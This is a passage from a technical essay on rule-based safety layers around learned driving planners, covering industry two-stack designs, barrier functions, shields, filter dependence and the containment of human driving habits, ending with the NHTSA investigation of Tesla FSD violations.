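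The CLA also has a human fallback. NVIDIA describes the system as enhanced Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must supervise it. A Level 2 system can return control to the driver after a failure, but in its safety report NVIDIA requires Level 3 and 4 systems to keep operating safely until they reach a "minimal-risk condition", such as a safe stop. eeNews Europe reports that Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA are using the same pair of stacks in an S-Class with Level 4 software, designed to support robotaxi services. The fallback in that car will have to reach a minimal-risk condition without a driver's help, because nobody can be expected to take the wheel.

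In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, links the two-stack design to the CLA's top safety rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. The rating covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, so it doesn't show how well the evaluator chooses between the stacks.

*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a more integrated design at General Motors, in which guardrails act directly on the planned trajectory and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins. GM can also reward progress and penalize collisions during training, so the planner may learn some of the same limits before the guardrails apply. Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, presents the design as an approach to 99% of everyday driving.

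Waymo has a separate onboard validation layer that checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic law, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* also describes the layer, but doesn't list its checks or say what happens when a trajectory fails one. In the same document, Waymo claims more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. The figure covers the whole system, and nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of the reduction comes from the validation layer.

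Mobileye builds RSS into its system as calculations. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, compare this to a chatbot that uses a calculator for long multiplication instead of learning to multiply. They also say imitating humans is somewhat problematic because many of them drive badly. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) likewise calls RSS a set of core safety principles that the software doesn't need to learn. In the published version of RSS, the formulas limit what the current planner may do, so an intervention doesn't have to involve a second planner.

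| System | What the rules or checks cover | What triggers an intervention | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet | Physical limits, traffic law, collision risk | Any failed check | The closest permitted lane-following plan |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AV | Guardrails, anomalies, uncertainty | Low confidence, possibly also a guardrail violation | The classical stack drives |
| GM | Physics, drivable space, safety margins | Not specified | Not specified |
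| Waymo | Physical limits and traffic law, according to *10 AI Lessons* | Not specified | Not specified |
| Mobileye | RSS distances | An unsafe distance, in published RSS | Braking or an end to sideways movement, in published RSS |

In the table, only SafetyNet reports both an intervention rate and results without the layer. The descriptions from the other four companies include neither, so they can't show whether the rules or the learned planner mainly determines how these cars drive.

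### Abrupt handovers

The learned plan and the fallback plan can both be good but incompatible. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van at 20 m/s. The learned plan is to change lanes and pass the van, while the fallback plan is to stop behind it. If the car switches to the fallback 100 m from the van, it has to brake at 2 m/s². At 50 m it needs 4 m/s², and at 25 m it needs 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. By then the car may also be halfway into the next lane.

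The checker has to test whether the current plan looks safe and whether the fallback could still take over a moment later. SafetyNet checks the learned plan itself, which may be why a permitted plan could bring the car so close to the dividing line that no good substitute remained.

Repeated switching causes further discomfort. A plan close to a threshold may pass in one cycle and fail in the next. At ten plans per second, a checker that wrongly rejects one plan in 1,000 would also interrupt the drive every 100 seconds on average. Engineers can require several consecutive passes before the learned planner regains control, but the fallback then drives for longer.

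### Simpler planners in unusual situations

A fallback is easier to verify partly because it can do less. SafetyNet's learned planner could steer around a parked car. If the planned path passed slightly too close and failed a check, the lane-following fallbacks might not include a way around, and the car would wait behind the parked one. Cases like this could account for some of the increase in passiveness.

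A harder problem with NVIDIA's arrangement is that the evaluator switches to the classical stack when confidence in the learned one is low, so the classical stack may have to handle the situations that are too unfamiliar for the learned one. Handling unfamiliar situations is Huang's reason for using a learned stack. He argues that nobody can collect an example of every situation, so the car needs a model that can break an unfamiliar one down into familiar ones.

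A fallback only has to bring the car to a safe stop, which on most city streets probably takes less understanding than completing the trip. Stopping safely can be harder on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. The learned stack can also be confident and wrong. A trigger based on confidence alone would miss this failure, so the guardrails in NVIDIA's diagram matter a great deal.

### Errors in shared perception

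If the perception software overlooks a pedestrian, the learned planner may choose a path through them. A checker that uses the same list of objects will approve that path, and the fallback won't brake for the pedestrian either. SafetyNet's planner and checks both depend on the car's perception system. In GM's design, the planner and the guardrails can use the same perception outputs. Waymo's validation layer is separate, but the large model behind its planner also produces signals for validating trajectories.

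Mobileye gives a mathematical argument for combining three components, which it calls Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Guardian checks the Primary's output, and the system uses the Fallback's output if that check fails. If each component fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined probability of error is of order ε². Mobileye's example is lane detection, but the same calculation applies to driving plans.

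Suppose each component fails in one case out of 100. The system fails if the Primary and the Guardian are both wrong, or if the Guardian rejects the Primary's output and the Fallback is wrong. If the failures are independent, this happens in about 3 cases out of 10,000. Suppose instead that in one case out of 1,000 a perception error makes all three fail, while each component's total failure rate stays at one in 100. The system then fails in about 12 cases out of 10,000, four times as often.

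NVIDIA claims some independence. Kani says the CLA's two stacks provide redundancy in both sensing and planning, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to "independent safety checks". Neither account specifies which sensors and perception software the stacks share. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a more radical solution, which is to develop two completely separate self-driving systems.

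Even separate systems can disagree. If each independently misses 1% of obstacles, a car that brakes when either one detects something will miss 0.01%. But if each also reports a non-existent obstacle in 1% of cases, the car will brake unnecessarily in about 2%. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) treats missed objects as the main safety concern, and argues that needless braking won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Under the RSS assumptions used earlier, 24 m is less than the safe distance for a driver following at 20 m/s.

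## Correcting single actions with barrier functions and shields

SafetyNet throws away a whole plan when one check fails. A safety filter can make a much smaller correction. The learned part proposes its next action, such as an acceleration, and the filter changes that action only as far as the rules require. The filter repeats this at the next time step, a fraction of a second later.

Accelerating for a tenth of a second rarely causes a crash by itself, so the filter has to evaluate the state that an action leads to. Engineers have several ways to do this.

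### A barrier function for car following

A control barrier function assigns a number h to every state of the car and its surroundings. The number is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A simple choice for car following is

h = d − 4 − v,

where d is the gap in metres and v is the car's own speed in m/s. The car must then keep one second of headway plus 4 m. At 20 m/s the limit is 24 m, which is exactly the gap that the learned style prefers in the running example.

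The filter acts before h reaches zero, because it limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant. A car far from the limit may approach it quickly, a car near the limit only slowly, and a car at the limit not at all. If the condition always holds, h can shrink towards zero but can't become negative.

The gap changes at the rate v_f − v, where v_f is the speed of the car ahead, and the car's own speed changes at its acceleration a. So ḣ = v_f − v − a, and the condition becomes

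a ≤ v_f − v + α(d − 4 − v).

Suppose α = 0.5, our car is driving at 20 m/s and the car ahead at 18 m/s.

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |
| 26 m | 2 | −1 m/s² |
| 28 m | 4 | 0 |
| 32 m | 8 | +2 m/s² |

The filter then selects the permitted action nearest to the learned one by minimising (a − a_learned)² subject to the limit. If the learned part outputs +0.5 m/s² at a gap of 28 m, the filter changes it to 0. An output of −1 m/s² passes unchanged.

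The constant α determines how early and how firmly the filter acts. If the learned part holds 20 m/s for as long as the filter allows, a filter with α = 0.5 starts braking 28 m behind the car ahead and never brakes harder than 0.5 m/s². With α = 2, braking starts at 25 m and reaches 1 m/s². In both cases the car ends up 22 m behind the car ahead, at 18 m/s.

When the action includes steering as well as acceleration, which safe action is "nearest" depends on how the formula weighs the two. Xiao Wang of the Technical University of Munich (not the Wang of the Karlsruhe intersection study) built such a filter for highway driving in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (2022). The formula gives turning rate and acceleration equal weight, so a change of 0.1 rad/s counts the same as a change of 0.1 m/s². At 20 m/s, however, turning at 0.1 rad/s produces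 a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², which passengers would notice far more than a 0.1 m/s² change in acceleration.

### Whether the car can brake hard enough

A function h is a barrier function only if the car always has an available action that satisfies the condition. The simple h above fails this test for a car with weak brakes. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, 24 m apart, and the front car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². To keep h from becoming negative, our car has to brake gradually harder, up to about 7.3 m/s². If it can, it stops about 4 m behind the other car. If its brakes reach only 4 m/s², it hits the other car at about 7.5 m/s.

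Engineers can avoid this by including the braking distances in h, though the barrier function's strictness depends on the distance they use. Xiao Wang sets h to the actual gap minus an RSS distance, so RSS provides the boundary and the barrier condition controls how the car approaches it. For simplicity, the formula assumes that our car reacts instantly and that both cars can brake equally hard. With the paper's default setting (α = 3 inside the safe set) and a front car that may brake fully at any moment, the filter would permit steady following at 20 m/s with a gap of only 6.7 m, or a third of a second, whereas the RSS parameters used earlier required 56.5 m.

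### From a written rule to a table of permitted actions

A shield is a safety filter that software derives from a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. In its driving example, formal rules keep the vehicle in the correct lane, below the speed limit and behind the line at a red light, while a learning algorithm handles smoothness and the driver's personal preferences.

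Engineers first write the rule in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). "Always keep a gap" becomes G(gap > 0). Software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between states, some of them marked unsafe, as events occur. The automaton stores whatever history the rule depends on. If the car must indicate for three seconds before changing lane, for example, the automaton counts the seconds.

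Engineers then add a simplified model of the traffic with a finite number of states, and the software treats the result as a game between the car and its environment. In each turn, the environment moves first, then the car. The car wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the play in safe states whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that lead to safe states.

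The game for car following is small enough to solve by hand. Let each turn last one second. The front car either holds its speed or slows by 5 m/s. Our car sees this and then speeds up by 5 m/s, holds its speed or slows by 5 m/s, and both cars travel for one second at their new speeds. When both start the turn at 20 m/s, the shield's table contains these entries:

| Gap | Front car holds its speed | Front car brakes |
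|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Hold or brake | Brake |
| 24 m | Hold or brake | Hold or brake |
| 30 m | Speed up, hold or brake | Hold or brake |

With a gap of 24 m, speeding up to 25 m/s would reduce the gap to 19 m. If the front car then braked to a standstill and our car did the same, our car would need 1 m more room to avoid a collision. The shield therefore blocks the action several seconds before any contact.

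The entries depend heavily on the traffic model. If the front car could lose 10 m/s in a turn, no action at 12 m would be safe after it braked, and the shield would have to keep our car from getting that close. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real environment might do. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, which keeps the game manageable even when the learned part is complicated.

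A shield can act before the learned part, by giving it a list of permitted actions to choose from, or after it, by changing the chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

### Predictive and reachability-based filters

While the car is driving, a predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, and permits the action if the whole sequence is safe. DriveIRL's filter works in much the same way, testing one second of driving followed by braking. Engineers don't need to describe the whole set of safe states in advance, but the filter can only identify a state as safe if one of its fallback manoeuvres works there.

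A reachability-based filter starts from the failure states and works backwards to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. For a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and has no room to swerve around a stationary obstacle, these are the states with a gap of less than v²/16, or 25 m at 20 m/s. All other states form the largest possible safe set. The filter can leave the learned component's actions unchanged anywhere inside this set and has to act only at the edge, where the car must brake fully.

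The exact calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Dividing the gap and the two speeds into 100 values each gives a million states, and adding the gap and speed of a second car raises that to ten billion. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate how safe each action is, and the filter switches to a learned safe policy when the estimate falls below a threshold.

Such estimates can be wrong, especially in situations that were rare in training. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold during operation, so that the filter intervenes earlier if recent estimates were too optimistic. They prove that, in the long run, the learned task policy takes the system below its safety margin on at most a share of steps that the user sets. If that share is 5% and there are ten steps per second, this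 still allows one such step every two seconds on average. Huriot and colleagues rightly call this a soft guarantee, though falling below the margin doesn't mean crashing.

| Filter | What engineers have to supply | What it guarantees if their assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A suitable h, equations of motion, limits on what others may do | The car never leaves the safe set that h defines |
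| Shield | A formal rule and a conservative model with finitely many states | The car never breaks the rule |
| Predictive | A model to simulate and a fallback manoeuvre | The car always has a checked way to reach a safe state |
| Reachability, exact | Equations of motion, limits on what others may do, a lot of computing | The car avoids failure from every state where that is possible |
| Reachability, learned | Training data and an acceptable error rate | A limit on errors in the long run |

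### Masking, replacement and projection during training

The three methods that Krasowski and colleagues distinguish can produce different driving from the same learned preferences. In the barrier example at 24 m, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or harder. Suppose the learned part ranks holding speed first and braking at 2.5 m/s² second, because drivers who brake in this situation usually brake fairly firmly. With masking, the filter removes the forbidden actions and the learned part selects 2.5 m/s². With projection, the filter changes holding speed to the nearest permitted action, braking at 2 m/s². With replacement, the car carries out the fallback action, which might be braking at 4 m/s².

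Masking follows the learned preferences best, but it needs a manageable list of actions. Xiao Wang chose to correct actions after the learned part outputs them because acceleration and steering vary continuously, and it can be intractable to compute the whole permitted region and build it into the learned part.

The choice also affects learning if engineers leave the filter on while the software learns by trial and error. With projection at 24 m, proposals of 0, −1 and −2 m/s² all become −2 m/s². All three earn the same reward, so the software can't learn from the reward that −2 is the right proposal.

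Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not limit how well the software can eventually perform, as many researchers have assumed it does. The proof applies to a *perfect* filter, which always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. An action is safe here if it keeps the system in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever.

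Their theorem shows that training under a perfect filter never leads to a failure, and that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems also converges in the filtered one. It also shows that if a policy scores within a small amount ε of the best score in the filtered problem, then with the filter still on, it scores within ε of the best safe policy.

The highest achievable score is the same in both problems. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter leaves its actions unchanged and its score stays the same. Every other policy becomes safe once the filter corrects it, so it can't score higher than the best safe policy.

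The theorem needs several conditions:

- A perfect filter exists, and it doesn't change over time.
- Every training run starts in a state from which the system can stay safe.
- The environment's behaviour and the rewards follow fixed laws, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter remains in place after training.

The first condition is the hardest for a car to meet. An RSS layer that requires 56.5 m rejects many actions that would never have led to a crash, so it isn't perfect in this sense. Training can't get the car to follow at 24 m; at best, the car learns to drive as well as the stricter rule permits. The third condition is also doubtful in traffic, since other drivers may change their behaviour as automated cars become common.

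The theorem covers only the final result of learning, not how long learning takes. In simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues saw no safety violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered software.

The advice to use the most permissive filter available can conflict with passengers' comfort, because a filter that intervenes only at the last possible moment has to brake hard. In the theorem, however, the reward depends on the action the car actually carries out, so a penalty for harsh braking can teach the software to slow down early enough to avoid the intervention. Without such a penalty, training does not favour slowing down early.

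### Policies that come to rely on the filter

Xiao Wang's highway experiments show what can happen when engineers later remove the filter. Wang made 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds each from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, and kept 30% for testing. In each scenario, the learned planner replaced one recorded vehicle. A second test used SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other drivers react. Some planners also received a penalty during training proportional to how much the filter corrected them.

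| Training | Filter during the test | Collisions, highD | Goal reached, highD | Collisions, SUMO | Goal reached, SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Off | 3.07% | 83.4% | 0.89% | 88.0% |
| Filter | On | 0 | 93.2% | 0 | 68.8% |
| Filter | Off | 29.27% | 47.7% | 4.49% | 35.3% |
| Filter and penalty | On | 0 | 88.1% | 0 | 82.4% |
| Filter and penalty | Off | 4.33% | 90.0% | 0.77% | 81.8% |

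With the filter on, containment held in every test run and there were no collisions. With about 900 highD test scenarios, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is far below the unfiltered planner's 3.07%.

Without the filter, the planner trained under it collided almost ten times as often as the planner trained without one. It also left the road in 18.9% of the highD scenarios and 34.2% of the SUMO ones. Xiao Wang attributes this to the planner never having experienced a risky situation in training. Masking unsafe actions instead of correcting them doesn't prevent this dependence either. An earlier lane-changing planner by Krasowski, Xiao Wang and Althoff used masking, and its collision rate rose from zero to 23% when the filter was removed.

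The penalty removed most of it. With the filter off, the planner trained with the penalty was about as safe as the one trained without a filter. It also reached its goal about as often with the filter on as with it off.

The filtered planner reached its goal as often as an unfiltered one on the recordings, but in SUMO its rate was 19 percentage points lower without the penalty and 6 points lower with it. The claim of equal rates in the paper's abstract is therefore true only for the recordings. Cars in the recordings can't react to the planner, so the SUMO result is probably the better guide to how the filter would affect the planner's success rate in real traffic.

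*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence in a simpler problem, where a simulated robot crosses a flat area with obstacles. It compared training with a barrier filter, with a reward that penalises unsafe proposals, and with both. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot succeeded.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off |
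|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Software trained with the filter alone again did worse when the filter was removed than software trained the ordinary way. Nearly all of the improvement without a run-time filter came from the reward, and adding the filter during training raised success by less than one percentage point. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, raising the success rate without a run-time filter from 87.6% with the reward alone to 91.7% with both. Yang and colleagues also trained a walking robot with both, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

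*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses the barrier condition only as a reward. Its small simulated vehicles, with a top speed of 1 m/s, share a busy four-way intersection. Filtering all of their actions at once is hard to compute, because each vehicle's limit depends on what the others do. Instead, a vehicle receives a penalty during training when its action violates the barrier condition, and the penalty grows with the size of the violation up to a maximum. This worked better than rewards based on distance or time to collision and was less sensitive to tuning. But it turns the constraint back into a penalty, so it can't guarantee that a vehicle will obey the rule.

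Dependence on the filter is less serious than it looks from these numbers if the car will always drive with the filter on. It still matters when the filter fails to act, for instance because it hasn't received the position of the car ahead. A planner that has seen that car might still avoid the crash if it learned to brake by itself, but might not if it always relied on correction. This supports the relocation claim, because training under a filter can move the car's ability to avoid collisions out of the learned planner and into the rules.

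### Filtering a policy that learned by imitation

Human demonstrations are usually recorded without a safety filter correcting the driver's actions. If a planner learned from such demonstrations, a correction can take it into situations they don't contain, where it may behave unpredictably.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this problem in simulated robot arms. Each arm learned one of three tasks from 200 human demonstrations, then had to perform it while a ball moved across the table. Without a filter to keep them from hitting the ball, the arms succeeded in 91% of runs on average. With a barrier-function filter that steered them away from the ball, success fell to 4%.

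Römer and colleagues' alternative filter slows or stops the arm but keeps it on its planned path. Average success was 69% when the rules forbade any contact and 72% when they allowed gentle contact. Success in these simulations still fell by about 20 percentage points, although Römer and colleagues say that their method preserves it. Nearly all of the loss came from the two harder tasks.

A car's filter can also brake along the planned path instead of steering away from it, as the fallback plans in DriveIRL and SafetyNet mostly do. However, Römer and colleagues withheld speed from the learned part so that moving slowly wouldn't produce inputs unlike its training data. Driving planners normally receive the car's speed as an input. If a filter holds a car at 12 m/s on a road where the recorded drivers all drove at 20 m/s, the planner's input is outside its training data even though the car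 hasn't left its path.

### Getting stuck, and braking again and again

A filter can keep a system safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a goal on the far side of a round obstacle. At the obstacle's edge, its preferred velocity points straight into the obstacle and the nearest permitted velocity is zero, so it stops. Neither the controller, whether learned or hand-written, nor the rule has a resting point there on its own, but combining them creates one, which control engineers call an undesired equilibrium.

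An unstable resting point does little harm, because the slightest sideways push sends the robot around the obstacle. A stable one draws in robots that start nearby. This can happen when the controller corrects sideways errors much more strongly than forward ones, pulling the robot back behind the obstacle as it begins to slip past. With an obstacle of radius 1 m centred 2 m from the goal, the resting point becomes stable once the sideways correction is more than three times as strong as the forward one. A car that returns firmly to the centre of its lane behind a parked van is in a similar position. The calculation doesn't carry over exactly, because a car can't move directly sideways.

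Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that stable resting points of this kind can occur for a large class of controllers and filter settings, even when the safe set has a simple convex shape. They also give conditions that rule out unbounded trajectories and limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same loop forever.

The same group looked for a remedy in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026). They jointly tuned the controller, α and the weights that define the "nearest" action, and penalised simulated runs that stayed away from the goal. With five obstacles, the system had three stable resting points and one unstable one before tuning. Afterwards, all the remaining resting points were unstable and every simulated run reached the goal. With a single round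 obstacle and this type of controller, one resting point is unavoidable, so tuning can at best make it unstable. All of these examples involve points that move in a plane and can change direction instantly.

This result casts some doubt on the idea that engineers can write the rules and train the style separately. Even if each part is sound by itself, the car may wait behind an obstacle indefinitely, and a collision count would not reveal the problem.

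Repeated braking has a related cause. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which a policy that didn't account for the filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides made the system oscillate. They call this "chattering".

A filter can also brake too hard once the car is outside the safe set. Xiao Wang's filter is meant to restore safety as quickly as possible after an illegal cut-in, so it raises α from 3 to the highest value that the time step allows, which is 25 for steps of 0.04 s. Suppose another driver moves in 22 m ahead at 18 m/s while our car is doing 20 m/s. In the simple example, h is then −2, meaning the gap is 2 m too short. With α = 0.5, our car must brake at 3 m/s² and regains the 2 m gradually. With α = 25, it would have to brake at 52 m/s², which no car can do. Xiao Wang's method then lowers α until a solution exists, but here it would still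 apply the hardest braking available.

Little is known about how often such braking happens on the road. Xiao Wang's test results cover collisions, road departures and goals reached, but not how hard the car braked. The penalty for corrections made the filter intervene much less during training, which should also make the ride smoother. The closest evidence from the road comes from Motional's tests in Las Vegas, where DriveIRL's screening filter increased the rate of uncomfortable events by about 50%.

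## Which human habits the rules let through

Human drivers follow too closely, speed and squeeze past cyclists, and a planner trained on their recordings may learn to do the same. The containment claim is that the rule layer keeps the executed driving within the rules despite these inherited habits.

### A guarantee for every learned cost

The strongest form of the claim is that the safety guarantee holds for every possible learned cost, provided the rule's assumptions hold and the car starts in a safe state. The RSS proof supports this, because the learned cost does not appear in it. The proof would still hold if engineers trained the cost on the worst drivers, or reversed its sign so that the planner picked the trajectories least like human driving.

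Testing can't give that kind of assurance. A test covers only the cost function the engineers trained, so they have to repeat the test whenever they retrain.

The same reasoning shows where the guarantee ends. Let H(τ) be any harm that a trajectory might do. Then for every θ,

H(τ*) ≤ max H(τ), over all τ in S(x).

The outcome can't be worse than the worst trajectory the rules allow, but a bad enough learned cost function can make it that bad. RSS limits H to zero if H counts the rear-end crashes that the car causes, but a distance rule puts no useful limit on H if H is the speed at which the car passes a school.

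### Forbidden, permitted and at the limit

Suppose the rule layer requires a gap of at least 22 m at 20 m/s, a figure that depends on the response time and braking rates its designers assumed. A car that has learned to keep a 24 m gap can continue to do so, but one that has learned to keep 18 m will stay at the 22 m minimum instead.

Some forbidden habits disappear completely, such as Urmson's example of rolling through stop signs. If a rule requires the car to come to a standstill, it stops, no matter how many of the demonstrators rolled through.

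Permitted habits, such as following at 24 m, survive intact, even if a careful driving instructor would want 40 m at this speed.

The preference for an 18 m gap belongs to neither group. The rule stops the car from following that closely but doesn't remove the preference, so the planner chooses the permitted gap closest to 18 m. The score fitted to the hurried drivers in the three-headway example would also keep the car at exactly 22 m. The car's safety then depends on the rule's assumptions being right.

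Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the one ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind starts braking one second later, but its worn tyres limit it to 7.2 m/s². To stop in time, it needs a gap of 20 + 27.8 − 25 = 22.8 m.

| Gap kept | Result |
|---|---|
| 24 m | Stops with 1.2 m to spare |
| 22 m | Hits the car ahead at 3.4 m/s (12 km/h) |
| 18 m | Hits the car ahead at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) |

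The rule helped the car that had learned from close followers, because it hit the other car much more slowly than it would have from 18 m. But the rule was supposed to guarantee no crash, and it failed when the brakes were slightly weaker than its designers had assumed. The car that preferred 24 m had 2 m in reserve, enough to cover an extra tenth of a second of delay at 20 m/s.

### Five habits and a distance rule

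The rule in this example covers only the gap to the vehicle ahead. It affects some common habits much more than others.

| Habit | Effect of the distance rule | A rule that would cover the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Close following | Stops it below the minimum | A larger minimum |
| Speeding | None on an empty road | A speed limit |
| Late braking | Stops the latest braking | A limit on planned deceleration |
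| Passing cyclists closely | None | A minimum sideways clearance |
| Not slowing near blocked views | None | An assumed vehicle just out of sight |

A distance rule allows speeding as long as the car keeps a longer gap. With the RSS values used earlier, two cars at 20 m/s need 56.5 m between them, and at 25 m/s they need 78 m. A car following another at 25 m/s in a 20 m/s zone therefore complies if it keeps the 78 m gap.

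**Late braking.** Suppose our car approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s. With the same values, the RSS safe distance is 81.5 m. A driver who brakes gently, at 2 m/s², has to begin 100 m away, while one who waits until 40 m has to brake at 5 m/s². RSS forbids waiting until 40 m, but it lets the car hold its speed until 81.5 m and for one more second, then brake at 4 m/s². A planner trained on late brakers could do this at every queue, stopping safely but braking twice as hard as the gentle driver.

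**Cyclists.** A rule about the vehicle ahead no longer applies once the car is alongside a cyclist. RSS's lateral formula covers this case, but with the values used earlier it requires only 0.45 m between two road users who are both going straight. The formula includes their sideways speeds but not their forward speeds, so it allows the same clearance at 5 m/s as at 25 m/s. Most cyclists would be terrified by a car passing half a metre away at 25 m/s. Tests can also miss close passes. In SafetyNet's simulations, the distance criterion for a close call was 25 cm, so a pass at 30 cm would not have met it.

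**Blocked views.** Suppose a parked lorry hides everything more than 30 m ahead. With a one-second response and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs 70 m to stop from 20 m/s. It has to slow to 12 m/s to be able to stop within 30 m, since 12 + 12²/8 = 30. Drivers who know the road often don't slow down, and usually nothing happens, so the recordings contain many examples of fast driving past blocked views and almost none of the consequences. A distance rule that uses only the list of detected objects misses this habit, because anything hidden behind the lorry isn't on the list. The rule layer in the Karlsruhe intersection study does cover it.

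### Habits in the training data

The training method doesn't distinguish good habits from bad ones. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* fits its weights to motorway recordings from Beijing and counts any departure from what the driver did as an error, even if it would have been an improvement. Safety is one weighted term among several. The efficiency term is the car's current speed minus the trajectory's average speed, with no reference to the speed limit, so a faster trajectory always scores better on it. If the recorded drivers were speeding, the fitted weights would reflect that as a stronger preference for efficiency.

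There is some evidence of how often the recorded drivers left less room than a rule would require. RSS violations occurred in 17.1% of Wang and colleagues' crossings, and headways fell below 1.7 s in 6.2% of DriveIRL's clips. Neither figure is a rate of dangerous driving, since RSS violations depend on the chosen parameters and many people would consider a 1.6 s gap ordinary.

The planner also won't necessarily show these habits at the same rates as human drivers. If it always takes the best-scoring candidate, it can turn a majority habit into a universal one, as in the three-headway example, or eliminate a minority habit. If one driver in six takes the right of way too aggressively in otherwise identical situations, the planner may never do it. But if those drivers all did it at one kind of junction, the planner may do it there every time.

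Comparing a planner with its human demonstrators can help identify which faults it inherited. For instance, DriveIRL tailgated when it ran without its filter, but this was probably a fault in the learning, because the human drivers' rate was zero on the same measure.

Speeding is a clearer example of behaviour that a distance rule lets through. In Tomov and colleagues' simulations, the filter did not change DriveIRL's score for speed-limit violations. Determining whether the planner learned to speed from human drivers would also require their score in the same scenarios.

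### Measuring containment

The most direct way to test which habits the rules let through is to train one planner on good drivers and another on bad ones, then run both with the rule layer on and off. The test belongs in simulation, since nobody should run a deliberately bad planner on a public road without its safety checks.

The comparison measures containment as the share of the difference between the two planners that disappears when the layer is on. The values below are for the car-following example with a minimum of 22 m.

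| Preferred gaps | Difference, layer off | Difference, layer on | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m and 18 m | 6 m | 0 | 100% |
| 18 m and 24 m | 6 m | 2 m | 67% |
| 24 m and 30 m | 6 m | 6 m | 0 |

How much of a human habit the rules let through depends heavily on which drivers one compares, so a single percentage for a whole system would mean little. In the 100% case, the layer makes the two planners identical by holding both cars at 22 m, which leaves neither car any margin if an assumption fails.

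If a planner learned to depend on its filter during training, as Xiao Wang's did, its driving with the filter switched off would make the demonstrators look like worse drivers than they were.

Another measure is the intervention rate, the share of time or of planning cycles in which the rule layer changes what the learned part would have done. In a screening planner, engineers can measure it by recording which candidate would have won without the rules. A high rate can mean the learned part is bad or the rules are too strict. It's also useful to record the size of each correction, because the rate counts a change from 21.9 m to 22 m the same as an emergency stop.

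A low intervention rate is just as ambiguous. The planner that prefers 24 m never triggers the layer, but neither does one trained with penalties to propose exactly 22 m, which keeps the car at the limit all the time. SafetyNet's fallback layer was in control for 7.9% of the driving time in San Francisco, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much of the remaining time the car spent just inside a threshold.

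Engineers can detect this by continuously recording the margin, which is the actual gap minus the gap the rule requires, and reporting how much of the time it is below, say, 1 m.

| Planner | Cycles with an intervention | Time within 1 m of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers 24 m | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers 18 m | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Trained to propose 22 m | 0 | Nearly all |

The margin is more informative when expressed in terms of the rule's own assumptions, such as response time. At 20 m/s, a margin of 2 m means that the car could respond 0.1 s later than assumed and still stop. A fleet with a typical margin of one second could tolerate quite serious errors in the rule's parameters, while a fleet that usually drives with no margin is safe only if every parameter is right. A low crash count in good weather would not distinguish the two fleets.

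### The investigation of Tesla's traffic violations

None of these measures is public for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), probably the best-known driving system based on neural networks, but there is an official record of some of its violations. On 7 October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began an investigation covering about 2.88 million vehicles. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

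Most of the reports concern red lights or oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a car using FSD entered an intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before entering. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Other reports describe cars that crossed double yellow lines or drove straight from a turn-only lane.

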